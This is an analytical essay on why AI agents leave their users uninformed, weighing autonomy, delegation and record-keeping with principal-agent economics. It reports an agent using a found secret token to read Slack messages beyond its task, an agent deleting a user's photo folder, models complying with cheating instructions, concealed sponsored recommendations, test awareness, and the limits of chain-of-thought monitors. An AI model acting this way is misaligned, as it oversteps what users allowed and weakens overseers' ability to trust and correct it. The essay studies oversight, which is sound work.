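The result goes in the predicted direction, but the agent's users, unlike the chatbot's, had also handed over the writing of the code, so someone who blames delegation would have predicted the same outcome. The students could also have opened the files and read them, so the experiment shows that they knew less, not that they were unable to find out. Defenders of the view can reply that the difference between not knowing and being unable to find out shrinks as runs get longer and fewer users read the transcript.

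### A system with a small job

Some highly autonomous systems are easy to understand. Feng and colleagues describe an agent that can use only a calculator. It runs in the background of an application and processes large numbers of sums without supervision, so it has a lot of autonomy, but its user knows almost everything it could be doing.

A small study, *HiLSVA* (Ai, Do and Wang, 2026), points the same way. Twelve people used agents to produce images from scientific data, such as a scan of a foot and a simulated hurricane. For the first three tasks, each participant worked once in a fully autonomous mode and once in each of two modes with more human involvement. They averaged 11.75 out of 12 on questions about the images, and seven chose full autonomy for a final task. But with scores so close to the maximum, a loss of understanding would hardly show. *HiLSVA* also doesn't report scores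 separately for each mode, and its questions concerned the images, not what the agents had done to make them.

Defenders have a good answer to the calculator objection. The prediction compares more and less autonomy on the same task, whereas the objection compares a calculator with an agent that can do far more. The calculator agent also wouldn't rank near the top of Mitchell and colleagues' scale, because people decided its only function in advance. How much autonomy hides depends on how many choices the agent has. An agent that makes ten unseen choices, with two options each time, could have taken any of 1,024 paths, while an agent with one option at each step has only one possible path, however long it runs unattended.

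This answer preserves the prediction but weakens the view, because it means that autonomy produces opacity only in combination with a broad task. Narrowing the task could then work as well as adding questions. Bengio and colleagues similarly allow that people might safely operate an agent with goals if its knowledge and actions were confined to one specialised field, such as driving a car.

### An agent that keeps asking

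Conversely, an agent can ask for approval constantly and still leave its user ignorant. The employee could have approved every booking without learning that a flexible fare would have fitted her budget. Feng and colleagues themselves ask how designers can keep approval from becoming a rubber stamp, and they note that an agent that needs one simple click to go ahead may be about as risky as one that needs none.

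In *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), a different team from the one that tested compaction, sorted 695 publicly documented incidents into 12 types of failure. They classed an incident as low in autonomy if the user was involved in each thing the system contributed, and as high if the agent led and the user only delegated, approved or observed. All 12 types occurred in both groups. Users couldn't tell what a system was doing, had done or was about to do in 38 incidents, 19 in each group.

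The low-autonomy cases usually involved a single hidden action or setting. In one, an Amazon Alexa speaker recorded a couple's private conversation and sent it to the husband's employee. With more autonomy, a whole series of actions could be hidden. One user asked Claude Cowork to tidy a desktop and couldn't see which files it was removing until a folder with about 15 years of family photographs had disappeared. Defenders of the view could fairly dispute that the Alexa case was one of low autonomy, since the speaker sent the recording without its owners noticing, which amounts to acting without asking.

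The even split is also less damaging to this view than it looks, because the low-autonomy group was nearly twice as large. Failures of visibility made up about 4% of low-autonomy incidents and 8% of high-autonomy ones. The gap was much wider for failures that people could see but had no chance to stop, which made up about 1% of low-autonomy incidents and 22% of high-autonomy ones. These figures describe what journalists and others reported, not how often agents fail, and Wang and colleagues draw no conclusions from differences in the counts. If the pattern held more generally, autonomy would reduce people's control more than their knowledge.

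The best reply to the whole objection is that frequent questions don't make an agent less autonomous. In Feng and colleagues' example, an agent that consults the user might ask what the user wants from the report, while an agent that seeks approval picks a format and asks for confirmation. The second agent has already made the decision, and would still be making the decisions if it asked for confirmation fifty times. An agent with less autonomy would have asked the employee, before looking at fares, whether her plans might change.

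That distinction is useful for designing agents, but it could make the prediction true by definition. If an agent counts as less autonomous only when its questions leave the user well informed, no experiment could find a poorly informed user at a low level of autonomy. A fair test would have to count the decisions users made themselves and separately measure what they knew about the other decisions.

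## The view that delegation is the source of the opacity

The number of decisions users made themselves is also a rough measure of how little they delegated, so people who blame autonomy for the opacity may be describing the effects of delegation. The employee who planned her trip with a chat assistant learned about the non-refundable fare and the registration fee only because she was doing the booking herself. When an agent did the work, it found the same facts but gave her only a total.

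On the delegation view, people learn about a task by doing it, and a person who hands it over learns only what the agent reports. Questions from the agent help less than one might expect, because a person asked "Shall I buy this one?" about a fare needs to know something about the other fares to answer sensibly. The idea that people learn by doing is close to common sense, but the website experiment can't confirm it, because the students with an agent gave up both the work and the control. Economists have studied delegation between people for decades, and their theory helps to separate the two.

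### Hidden action and hidden information

In economics, an agent is anyone who acts on another's behalf, such as a doctor, a company manager or a tenant farmer. In the usual situation, as Arrow (1984) describes it in *The Economics of Agency*, the agent chooses an action that affects both himself and the principal, the person he acts for. The principal can't see the action, and she can't infer it from the outcome because the outcome depends partly on chance. Arrow calls this *hidden action*. For example, a patient who recovers slowly can't tell whether her doctor was careless or she was unlucky.

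*Hidden information* arises when the agent has observed something that the principal hasn't. The principal may see exactly what the agent does and still not know whether it was right, given what the agent had observed. For example, a patient can watch her doctor write a prescription without being able to judge whether it is the right one.

In the trip example, the employee never saw the agent cancel the conference hotel, so the cancellation was a hidden action. The reason for it was hidden information, because the agent had opened the registration page and she hadn't. A complete action log would show the cancellation in one line, but to judge whether it was sensible, she would also need the fee, the prices of the other hotels and the price of the flexible ticket. The trace may contain all of these, but she would need time to read it.

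Holmstrom (1979), in *Moral hazard and observability*, analyzed what is lost when a principal cannot observe an agent's actions and can pay only for results. One of his examples is a repairman whose effort determines how long, on average, a machine runs before it breaks down. If the owner could observe the effort, the best contract in this example would pay a fixed wage and require one unit of effort. Because the owner sees only how long the machine ran, the repairman's pay has to depend on the running time, and therefore partly on luck. The repairman dislikes that risk, and under the best available contract he puts in only half a unit of effort. Holmstrom also proved that any further information about the agent's action, however imperfect, can make both the principal and the agent better off.

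Not all of this applies to software. The repairman works less because he finds effort unpleasant, but nobody has to compensate a language model for the effort of a long search. Holmstrom points out that the loss disappears in the extreme case where the agent doesn't mind effort up to some limit. Users also don't pay their agents by results, so his proof about imperfect information, which concerns what the two sides can write into a contract, doesn't apply directly. But an agent with no reason to slack can still leave its user uninformed. The employee didn't know about the flexible fare even though her agent was diligent.

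### From human agents to AI agents

In *Governing AI Agents*, Kolt (2025) combines this theory with the law of agency, the rules for relationships in which one person acts for another. He uses the law to analyse AI agents without claiming that it applies to them. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, the standard summary of the US rules, still treats a computer program as an instrument of whoever uses it.

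Kolt finds the same imbalance of information before and after the agent acts. Beforehand, a user has limited knowledge of what an agent can do, especially if she is the first to try it on a particular kind of work. Afterwards, she may find it hard to tell whether the agent did the job well or honestly. With human agents, this gets harder as tasks become more complex and the agents get more discretion, because monitoring them takes more effort and simple measures of performance become misleading. Kolt expects AI agents to be similar, and adds that their speed and scale, and the surprising methods they may use, could make the usual monitoring ineffective.

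Kolt's main example is a user who tells an agent to make $1 million on a retail website within a few months, starting with $100,000. The user doesn't specify which website to use, what to sell or how to market it, so the agent has to decide. Kolt warns that capable agents are likely to achieve goals that are easy to measure at the expense of those that are hard to measure, so this agent might make its profit by dubious means. The employee's report had the same bias on a smaller scale. It included the $110 she had saved, which is easy to calculate, but left out the forty-minute journey to the conference and the value of being able to change her flight.

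The law partly addresses these problems when the agent is human. The agent must tell the principal any facts that he knows she would want, must interpret her instructions reasonably, and must sometimes ask her what she meant. An AI agent that met these standards would have told the employee about the flexible ticket. But Kolt points out that researchers don't yet know how to establish what an AI agent "knows", which makes a duty to disclose it hard to apply. Answering more questions also takes the user's time, and enough of them would remove the benefit of delegating. If an agent passes part of the work to a sub-agent, the same imbalance can arise between the two.

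Kolt is more cautious about motives. Economists usually trace these problems to self-interest, but he thinks the evidence that AI agents pursue their own interests is limited, though growing, so human delegation is an imperfect guide to disloyalty in AI agents. This limitation matters less for the gap in knowledge between principal and agent, which arises even when the agent is perfectly honest.

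### Why a principal stops looking

A principal knows less when somebody else does the work, and she may also decide that finding out isn't worth the trouble. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) models when this happens in firms. It distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. If a manager signs whatever her better-informed subordinate proposes, she has formal authority but the subordinate has real authority.

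In their model, a principal and an agent face several possible projects that look alike until somebody investigates. The principal becomes informed with probability *E*, which she chooses through how much effort she puts into investigating. The agent becomes informed with probability *e*. Suppose the principal's favourite project is worth 1 to her, and the agent's favourite is worth *a* to her on average, where *a* is less than 1 because their interests don't fully coincide. If neither learns anything, they do nothing, which is worth 0. For simplicity, let the principal's cost of investigating be *E*²/2, so that each increase in *E* costs more than the one before.

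If the principal keeps the right to decide, her expected payoff is

*E* + (1 − *E*)*ea* − *E*²/2.

With probability *E* she is informed and picks her favourite. Otherwise, if the agent is informed, she accepts his proposal, because his favourite is worth more to her than nothing. A small increase in *E* therefore gains her 1 − *ae* per unit and costs her *E* per unit. She stops looking when the two are equal:

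*E* = 1 − *ae*.

If she delegates the right to decide, an informed agent picks his own favourite and she can't overrule him. What she learns makes a difference only when he has learned nothing, in which case she suggests her favourite and he carries it out. Her payoff is now

*ea* + (1 − *e*)*E* − *E*²/2,

and the same reasoning gives

*E* = 1 − *e*.

Subtracting one result from the other shows that delegation lowers *E* by *e*(1 − *a*). The table gives the values for *a* = 0.8, which represents an agent whose choices are usually close to what the principal wants.

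| Agent's chance of being informed (*e*) | *E* if she keeps authority | *E* if she delegates | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| 0.9 | 0.28 | 0.10 | 0.18 |

The results support the delegation view, since the principal is less likely to be informed whenever she delegates to an agent who might learn something. But delegation isn't the only cause, because a more capable agent gives her less reason to look for information whether or not she delegates. If the agent's chance of being informed rises from 0.5 to 0.9 while she keeps all her authority, *E* falls from 0.60 to 0.28. Delegating then lowers *E* to 0.10, which is a smaller drop.

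Trust has a similar effect. If *a* were 1, the agent would always choose what she would have chosen, so delegating would make no difference. At *e* = 0.9, however, she would have only a one-in-ten chance of being informed either way. She would lose nothing on that decision, but she would find it hard to notice if the agent's choices later stopped matching hers.

The principal's attention is also limited. Aghion and Tirole extend the model to a principal with several subordinates, where the cost depends on her total effort. With *m* identical agents and the same simple cost, she spends *E* = (1 − *ae*)/*m* on each. A principal who keeps her authority over three agents with *e* = 0.5 has a 0.20 chance of being informed about each, compared with 0.60 for a single agent. Somebody who runs several AI agents at once and insists on approving everything may know less about any one of them than somebody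 who delegates fully to one.

### How far the model applies to AI agents

Aghion and Tirole wrote about firms, and reading *E* as a measure of transparency goes beyond what they claim. *E* is the chance that a principal becomes informed given how hard she chooses to look, whereas opacity concerns what she could find out. A user who never opens a perfect record of what her agent did would have a low *E*, even though the agent's opacity is low.

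The difficulty of looking connects the two. If better records made it easier to become informed, she would look more often. If the difficulty is multiplied by a factor *c*, both formulas are divided by *c*. At *e* = 0.9, records that cut the difficulty by about 64% would raise *E* under delegation from 0.10 to 0.28, the level she would have had if she had kept her authority and the old records. So even if delegation causes much of the ignorance, better records could reduce it, as could keeping more authority.

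In the full model, delegation also makes a subordinate work harder to become informed, because he knows that nobody will overrule him. This raises *e* and lowers the principal's *E* further. It probably doesn't happen with a software agent, whose thoroughness depends on its developer, its instructions and how much computing time it gets. Holding *e* fixed, as the table does, is therefore more reasonable for AI agents than for employees.

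Full delegation, in which the principal can never overrule the agent, is also too extreme for most consumer products. Aghion and Tirole describe an intermediate arrangement that fits them better. The agent acts without prior approval, and the principal can evaluate the result afterwards and reverse it at a cost, so she reverses it only when the loss from keeping it is large. The employee could still have replaced her non-refundable ticket, but she would have lost up to $620 to gain flexibility that she had been willing to pay $90 for. After the agent bought the ticket, she had little reason to find out about the other fare.

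One of their results goes against the delegation view. Suppose the agent has information that would make it easier for the principal to investigate, and can choose whether to share it. If she has kept her authority and their interests differ enough, he does better to withhold it, because she might use it to overrule him. If she has delegated the decision to him, he has no such reason, and in the basic model he always benefits when she is better informed. A principal who keeps her authority can therefore make her agent less forthcoming. The result assumes that the agent has its own preferences about the outcome, so it is less relevant to the booking agent than to the AI systems with unintended goals that worry Bengio and colleagues.

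### Delegation and autonomy pulled apart

The trip can also be arranged in four ways that vary delegation and autonomy separately. Each entry shows what the employee would know when the agent finished.

| | The agent asks before each payment | The agent never asks |
|---|---|---|
| **She specifies the flight, fare and hotel** | What she chose, what she turned down, and that each purchase went through | What she chose and what she turned down, but not whether anything went wrong along the way |
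| **She gives only the dates and the budget** | What the agent bought, but not what it turned down | The total, and whatever else the agent includes in its report |

On both views, she should know most in the top left and least in the bottom right. The other two arrangements are more informative because the views make different predictions about them. If autonomy is the source of the opacity, she should know more when the agent asks about every payment, but if delegation is the source, she should know more when she has specified everything and the agent works unattended.

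Delegation looks like the better explanation for the gaps in her knowledge that mattered most on this trip. If she names the exact ticket, an agent can work all night without asking her anything, and she will still know in the morning that she can change her flight. An agent that asks her to approve a $620 ticket leaves her unaware of the $710 one. But if the airline changes the departure time while an unattended agent is making the purchase, or the site charges her card twice, she finds out only when she next looks, which may be too late to cancel. Delegation mainly hides the alternatives and the reasons for choosing between them, whereas autonomy mainly keeps her from learning of events in time to respond. That would fit the publicly reported incidents, where high autonomy was associated much more strongly with having no chance to stop a failure than with being unable to see it.

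A researcher could turn these thought experiments into real ones by giving the same task to four groups and testing what each group knew afterwards. The comparison would have to account for the time each group spent. The employee who specifies a flight knows about the fares because she has already done the research, which is the longest part of the job, so much of her extra knowledge comes from the extra time she spent. Usage data may show how often people choose to spend that time, but not what they know as a result.

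### An agent that asks about everything

Someone who blames autonomy for the opacity could object that delegation alone does not cause it. If the agent had to ask before every step, its user would see every step, however broad her original instruction was.

The trouble is that seeing a proposal isn't the same as being able to judge it. Aghion and Tirole's principal approves an agent's proposal when she is uninformed, because it is probably better than anything she could pick blindly. The formulas above assume that the two investigate at the same time, but an approval prompt arrives after the agent has done its research. In that version of the model, *E* no longer depends on *e*. Checking can only improve a decision that is already worth *a* to her, so

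*E* = 1 − *a*.

With *a* = 0.8, she successfully investigates one proposal in five and approves the rest without knowing whether there was a better option. She has kept all her formal authority, and the agent never acts without asking. If she had given up the right to overrule the agent's proposal, she would gain nothing by checking it, and *E* would be zero. The approval step is worth something, but far less than the objection implies.

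The model probably overstates how much she trusts the agent in some cases, because it assumes that accepting the agent's favourite is better for her than doing nothing. That may be true of hotel bookings, but when an agent can empty an inbox, an uninformed user would often do better to refuse. Time pressure works in the other direction. Aghion and Tirole show that a principal investigates less when a decision is urgent, as it is when a fare expires in ten minutes.

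The objection is right about one limiting case. In the table of results, delegation makes no difference when *e* = 0, because an agent that learns nothing has no information to hide. An AI agent could come close to this if it had to show its user every page before acting on it, so that it never had information she lacked. She would then know about the flexible fare, the fee and the other hotels, but asking her that often would undo most of the delegation, because she would have to read and judge everything herself.

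### Vague instructions and deniability

Some principals don't want to know what their agents do. In *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (*Nature*, 2025), Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues tested whether people cheat more when they can get a machine to cheat without explicitly telling it to. Participants saw the results of ten die rolls in private and earned one US cent for each point reported, so they could earn more by reporting higher numbers than they had rolled.

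The researchers randomly assigned 597 people to four groups. One group reported their own die rolls. The other three had a machine do the reporting, each instructing it differently. The first of these wrote a rule for each of the six possible rolls. The second picked one of three sets of example reports on which to train the machine: one with honest reports, one in which every report was a six, and one in which some reports were exaggerated. The third set a dial with seven positions, from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit".

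| Who reported | What the participant had to specify | Honest participants |
|---|---|---|
| The participant | Every report | About 95% |
| A machine following rules | The number to report for each possible roll | About 75% |
| A machine trained on examples | A set of reports to imitate | About 50% |
| A machine given a goal | A position between accuracy and profit | About 15% |

A second study, with 801 people, let those in the machine conditions choose whether to delegate. About half chose to delegate, whichever kind of instruction was available, and they were honest at almost the same rates as those who delegated in the first study.

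The design happens to separate delegation from autonomy quite well. In all three machine conditions, the machine reported the rolls without consulting anyone. The conditions differed in how much the participant left for the machine to work out, and honesty fell as that amount grew. The researchers had not expected the drop from 95% to 75% when people wrote explicit rules. Those participants left the machine no discretion, so having something else make the report may have been enough to change some people's behaviour.

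But the experiments measured dishonesty and didn't test what participants knew. When Köbis and colleagues showed the example sets to a separate group, the most common predictions of how a machine trained on each set would behave were accurate. So many participants who chose the dishonest examples probably had a good idea of what they would get. The vague instruction mainly spared them from having to ask for cheating outright. An employee who tells an agent to get her the lowest price by any means, and doesn't ask how, can later say truthfully that she never told it to claim a student discount. Users may welcome this kind of opacity, and an action log that nobody has to read would do little to reduce it.

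The effect was much weaker when people wrote instructions in ordinary language, as users of current agents do. In a third study, 390 people wrote instructions for both a human and a machine. By their own description, they asked for some cheating in about a quarter of the instructions, roughly the same proportion as with explicit rules, and there was no evidence that they asked machines to cheat more than they asked humans to. A fourth study used a tax game in which undeclared income reduced a donation to the Red Cross. Participants on average wanted a machine to declare 83% of the income and a human to declare 85%, a small but statistically significant difference.

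The human and AI agents differed more than the instructions they were given. Human agents carried out only about 25% to 40% of the instructions to cheat fully, even though refusing cost them money. The four language models (GPT-4, GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet) carried out about 95% of them in the die game and 60% in the tax game. These models are old now, and the percentages may be quite different for current ones. The comparison still shows one way delegation to people can be less opaque, because a subordinate who refuses makes the principal confront a request she could have avoided thinking about if the subordinate had complied.

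### Responsibility without knowledge

A principal who doesn't know what her agent did may still have to answer for it. One school of thought treats whatever an AI agent does as indirect human agency, so responsibility never passes to the machine. In *Asymmetric Communication*, Fenoglio (2026) defends the claim about responsibility on philosophical grounds. He argues that a language model can produce sentences that people use as promises or reasons, but only people can take on commitments, face challenges to them and bear the consequences. On his account, responsibility depends on having a position in that human practice, and evidence of greater ability can't by itself give a machine such a position.

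If Fenoglio is right, the employee is answerable for a hotel cancellation she knew nothing about, or perhaps the company that made the agent is, but the agent isn't. In a chat, the person who relies on a reply has at least had the chance to read it. When an agent writes to a hotel, its user may have to answer for a message she has never seen. This makes the opacity of agents more serious, but Fenoglio's argument can't explain why people know less about what agents do, because it applies to every output of a language model, including a chat assistant's.

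People hand important matters to lawyers and brokers without watching them work. In *AI Agents Are Not Ready to be Agents*, Cheong, Hua and colleagues argue that this is possible because the law gives human agents duties towards the people they represent and makes them liable if they fail. They place AI agents between digital platforms, to which people delegate little, and human agents, to whom people delegate fully. In their view, users now delegate heavily to systems that can't meet any of four central duties.

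*Loyalty* requires an agent to act only for the principal. But an AI agent's behaviour also depends on the company that trained the model, the company that runs it and the developer who built the harness. Cheong and colleagues cite a test of 23 language models in which most recommended sponsored products over cheaper equivalents and concealed the sponsorship. The employee could have delegated her hotel search to an agent that had somebody else's instructions, and her own request would not have revealed this.

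*Disclosure* requires an agent to keep the principal informed of what she would want to know. A builder can usually estimate what a job will cost, but an AI agent's use of computing resources on the same coding task can vary up to 30-fold between runs, according to another cited study, and models underestimate how much they will use.

*Care* means meeting the standard of a competent professional, and no profession has yet set such a standard for AI agents. Benchmarks rank models without establishing what level of performance is acceptable. *Obedience* means following lawful instructions from the right person. AI agents lose track of instructions in long runs, and they may follow a stranger's instructions in text they read.

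Cheong and colleagues refine the delegation view. Delegating to a lawyer also leaves a client ignorant, but she has some protection against the consequences, and a user who gives an AI agent the same authority has less. The evidence is one-sided, however, because it consists mostly of failures by AI systems and includes no test of human agents on the same tasks. Lawyers and brokers also fall short of their duties. Some of the failures don't come from delegation. A chat assistant can favour a sponsored hotel as easily as an agent can, although its user can compare prices before she books.

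The threat of liability can't make an AI agent more careful, because the agent has no money, reputation or freedom to lose. The obvious alternative is to hold the companies behind it responsible, but someone would first have to establish which of them caused the harm. Cheong and colleagues point out that the same harmful action might result from inadequate testing, a risk a company knowingly took, or a restriction it added to prevent something worse. Without internal logs or the developer's instructions to the model, an outsider can hardly tell these causes apart.

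## The view that agents can be easier to inspect than chatbots or people

A missing log is easier to fix than a missing duty of loyalty, since somebody only has to start keeping the log. On the third view of why agents leave people uninformed, most of the problem is of this kind. The employee knew little about her trip because nobody kept the right records or showed them to her. If the harness had saved the search results and something had brought them to her attention, she could have learned about the flexible fare without changing the agent's authority or its freedom to act.

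Supporters of this view can argue that an agent may be easier to inspect than a chat assistant or a person.

### What software can record and repeat

Suppose a manager wants to know why the employee stayed forty minutes from the conference. If a human assistant had booked the trip, the manager would find invoices and perhaps some emails, but probably no list of the hotels considered, and would have to rely on the assistant's memory for the reasons. If the employee had booked it herself on a chat assistant's advice, the transcript would contain the advice but not show whether she followed it.

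An agent's harness can record the searches, the payments and the cancellation in one log, in order, with the time, details and result of each call. The manager could also search the logs of every employee's agent for cancelled hotels. An employer could get something similar from a human assistant by recording their screen all day, but most assistants would object.

Investigators can also rerun an agent from an earlier point, which they can't do with a person. They could restore the agent to its state just before it bought the $620 ticket, add a line saying that the employee's meeting might move, and see whether it buys the flexible ticket instead.

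OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a similar test using 54,218 past tasks from the company's internal use of Codex, its coding agent. Researchers kept each conversation unchanged up to the last turn, then had GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol each regenerate that turn. Another language model simulated the outside tools and could run code in a reconstructed copy of the workspace. When a judging model compared Astra's repeated runs with the originals, it mistook the repeated run for the real one 42.6% of the time. If the two were indistinguishable, the figure would be 50%.

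A monitor, also a language model, then graded each turn for misbehaviour. It flagged 34 of Astra's turns (0.063%) and 73 of GPT-5.6 Sol's (0.135%) as serious, meaning that a reasonable user probably wouldn't expect the action and would strongly object to it. In one case, the user had asked Astra to investigate duplicate notifications. Astra found a secret access token in a running service's settings and used it to read Slack messages, although nothing in the conversation explicitly allowed this. A user who checked only whether the duplicates had stopped would not have noticed.

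Repeated runs don't exactly reproduce the originals. Astra's written reasoning showed awareness of a possible test in 9.6% of the repeated runs, compared with 0.76% of the original runs, which came from several models. Astra may therefore not always have behaved as it would in real work. The method also needs a copy of the agent's surroundings, and past airline prices are harder to restore than a folder of code.

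### What written reasoning adds

A log of tool calls doesn't show why the agent cancelled the conference hotel. An investigator can look for the reason in the model's chain of thought, the working that current models write out before they act or answer. Models write it mainly because it improves their performance, as *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) points out, but another model can also read it.

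In a 2025 position paper, Korbak and colleagues proposed having one model inspect another's reasoning and flag what it finds, as one part of a strategy for overseeing AI systems. They also asked developers to report how well their models' reasoning supports such monitoring. OpenAI's chief scientist co-wrote the paper, as Constantin notes in *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (2026).

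Researchers call this property monitorability. *Monitoring Monitorability*, by Guan, Wang and colleagues, proposed three kinds of test for it. In an intervention test, researchers change something in the agent's situation, for example by adding a hint, and ask a monitor whether the change influenced the answer. In a process test, the task has few valid solutions, and the monitor must identify which steps the model took. In an outcome test, the monitor judges whether, say, a coding agent cheated, and researchers compare its verdict with an independent check.

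A monitor could catch every case of misbehaviour by flagging everything, so the score also has to penalise false alarms. In its basic form it is

score = TPR × TNR,

where TPR (the true positive rate) is the share of real cases that the monitor catches, and TNR (the true negative rate) is the share of innocent cases that it clears. A monitor that catches 80% of real cases and clears 90% of innocent ones scores 0.72. One that flags everything scores zero.

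OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) reported that monitoring a model's reasoning can be far more effective than monitoring its actions and outputs alone. In OpenAI's tests of Astra in September 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol, acting as the monitor, also did substantially better when it could read Astra's reasoning than when it saw only actions and final answers.

This is the best evidence for the third view, and in one respect it is cleaner than the evidence for the other two. The agent, task, authority and degree of autonomy stay the same across these comparisons. Only the reader's access to the record varies, and this affects what the reader can find out. However, the reader is a model, and researchers gave it a question they chose because they could check the answer, whereas nobody told the employee to ask about flexible fares.

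Some results from the same tests count against this view. Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's at most lengths, largely because Astra tended to write less and sometimes wrote almost nothing. A monitor that saw the full record also generally did worse on Astra, although one that saw only its actions did better. Astra can also do far more than earlier models without writing any reasoning. Tests by the UK's AI Security Institute suggest that the length of task it can manage this way may have grown about tenfold.

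OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) concludes that the trend will continue and that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more intelligent. It relies on indirect measures that it describes as imperfect, one of which is how much a model can do without written reasoning. Other researchers are developing models whose intermediate steps are never put into words. Written reasoning also may not show what drove an action. *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* (2026) notes that models often rely on cues in their input without mentioning them.

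Most of these measurements come from one company testing its own models. In April 2026 OpenAI released datasets and code from its tests so that other developers could report comparable results. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) already covers a successor to Astra, so the September figures may not describe current models well.

### A reader with enough time

One person would need about 4,500 hours, or more than two years of full-time work, to read OpenAI's 54,218 repeated tasks at five minutes each. Kolt's doubts about monitoring are surely justified when humans do all the reading. A second model can read everything and pass on only what looks serious. For Astra, that left 34 turns, which a person could examine in an afternoon. But the monitor also gave lower-severity flags to about 7,400 tasks, which would take the same person about 15 weeks to read.

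False alarms can overwhelm the people who review the flags. If the monitor had wrongly flagged 1% of innocent turns as serious, it would have produced about 540 false alarms, and the real cases would have been hard to find among them. The actual number of flags shows that false alarms were much rarer than that, but not how many serious actions the monitor missed.

OpenAI now reviews its internal traffic in layers, according to its *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026). The first layer is a set of probes that check the model's internal activity, followed by a reviewing model, an agent that investigates, an automated investigation, and finally people. The layers are presumably ordered by the resources they need, so that the least demanding checks cover everything and the most demanding cover only what looks suspicious. When OpenAI released Astra, it extended similar monitoring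 to its customers' use of the model with tools, and reported that this takes significant computing power.

Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, used Claude to classify 998,481 tool calls from customers' systems for *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study of how people use agents. No human team could realistically have sorted that many. Claude judged that 73% of the calls had a person involved in some way and that 0.8% were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. When researchers checked a sample by hand, Claude was nearly always right if it had found no human involvement, but it sometimes found involvement where there was none. Its errors therefore tended to overstate human involvement, which makes the 73% an upper limit.

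### Existing, available and understood

A record helps the employee only if it exists, she or someone acting for her can access it, and whoever reads it understands it. A company can truthfully say that its agent keeps a log even if only the first condition holds.

The conditions multiply. Suppose, for illustration, that a harness records 95% of what matters about a run, the vendor shows users half of that, and users correctly interpret two-thirds of what they see. Users would then understand roughly 32% of what matters. Perfect recording would raise this to 33%, while showing users the whole record would raise it to 63%.

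Different companies may also hold different parts of the record. The table assumes that the company running the employee's travel agent rents its model from another company, as many do.

| Who | What they could have on record | What they would lack |
|---|---|---|
| The employee | The bookings, the agent's report and whatever trace the product displays | Anything the vendor doesn't display |
| The company that runs the agent | Every tool call and result, and any reasoning that the model's provider passes on | Reasoning that the provider withholds |
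| The model's provider | Each request to the model and the text it produced | A reliable way to tell which requests belong to the same trip |
| The airline and the hotels | The purchase, the reservations and the cancellation | The searches and the reasons |

The provider's limited view is the most surprising, because its model chose every step. A customer's harness sends a new request on each pass through the loop. Anthropic can't reliably link these requests into sessions, so it analyses tool calls one by one, except in Claude Code, its own coding agent, where it can follow whole sessions. It also couldn't tell whether the financial trades Claude ordered were real or simulated, or whether a person later reviewed an agent's work. Mitchell and colleagues worry about actions that each look safe but together cause harm, which a provider is badly placed to notice if it can't connect the actions.

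Users often can't see the whole run either. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) recorded 45 items of information about each of 30 prominent agents at the end of 2025, using public sources such as product documentation and demonstrations. Ten agents provided detailed traces of their actions with visible reasoning. Six showed summaries of their reasoning without detailed tool calls. Twelve offered no usage monitoring, or only a notice when the user reached a usage limit. For many agents built for businesses, public information didn't show whether customers could monitor individual runs.

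Only a third of these products documented the kind of trace on which OpenAI's monitors did best. Nearly all the agents ran on GPT, Claude or Gemini models, which can write out their reasoning, so the other two-thirds may keep a trace internally that users don't have.

Developers disclosed least about safety. Staufer and colleagues found no public information for 135 of the 240 safety items (56%), compared with 227 of all 1,350 items (17%). This share was highest for business agents, at 66%, and lowest for chat products with tools, at 44%. Only four of the 30 agents had a safety document about the agent itself and not just its underlying model.

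An empty entry means only that the researchers found no public information, and the company may have done work it didn't publish. The researchers didn't test the products. They gave developers four weeks to correct the entries, but only four of the 30 offered substantive comments. The survey also predates Muse and Dots. If Meta's promised audit trail is as complete as the company says, Muse would support the third view.

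Outside experts, like users, can lack access to a model's reasoning. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, could read Astra's reasoning on two of its three testing days. But it had no access to GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning, so it used the older GPT-5.5 instead when comparing how often models showed awareness of being tested.

Some of this secrecy protects users. A log of the employee's trip would include parts of her calendar and possibly her email, so opening it to investigators would also expose her private information. Privacy rules also kept Anthropic's researchers from inspecting the customer data behind Claude's classifications, which is one reason they relied on a model whose errors they could only partly check.

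Even a reader with access to a record can misunderstand it. In one of the Astra tests, the monitor had to judge whether the agent had obtained the user's confirmation before taking certain actions. OpenAI's researchers read the trajectories and found that most of the missed cases came from mismatches between the monitor and the grader, not from hidden reasoning. Sometimes the user had given approval in a later message, which wasn't visible to a monitor restricted to the reasoning, and sometimes the monitor and the grader differed on which file operation needed confirmation. On a coding test, the monitor raised false alarms about GPT-5.6 Sol because the model's reasoning included shortcuts that it had tried and then removed.

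Established methods for explaining machine learning don't help much here. Many explain a single output, for instance by estimating how much each part of the input contributed to it. Such a method might connect the $620 ticket with the word "budget" in the employee's request, but the hotel cancellation depended on a page that the agent opened several steps later. *Interpreting Agentic Systems* (Zhu, Gandhi and colleagues, 2026) argues that methods built for static models fall short when decisions accumulate over time, and that developers should design agents to be traceable from the start. The paper reviews existing methods and doesn't test a traceable design.

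For the travel agent, such a design could be simple. The harness would save the options available to the agent at each purchase and the one it chose. A second model would then list the other options that fitted the budget, and the employee could read the list in a minute. The $710 flexible ticket would be on it, as long as the vendor gave the second model access to the search results.

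## Whether the model or the product decides how much users hand over

If the company behind the employee's travel agent replaced its model with a more capable one and changed nothing else, she might hand over more of her next trip, or she might hand over the same amount until the company redesigned its screens. The three views of why agents leave people uninformed first differ on which outcome is more likely.

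People who blame autonomy disagree about whether to change the product or the model. Feng and colleagues treat autonomy as a design decision, so a product could reduce it without using a weaker model, whereas Bengio and colleagues want a different kind of model. On the delegation view, the user decides how much to hand over, although Aghion and Tirole's formulas imply that a more capable agent gives her less reason to check what it does, even if she keeps all her authority. Better records would help in either case, but a user who hands over more also has more records to read.

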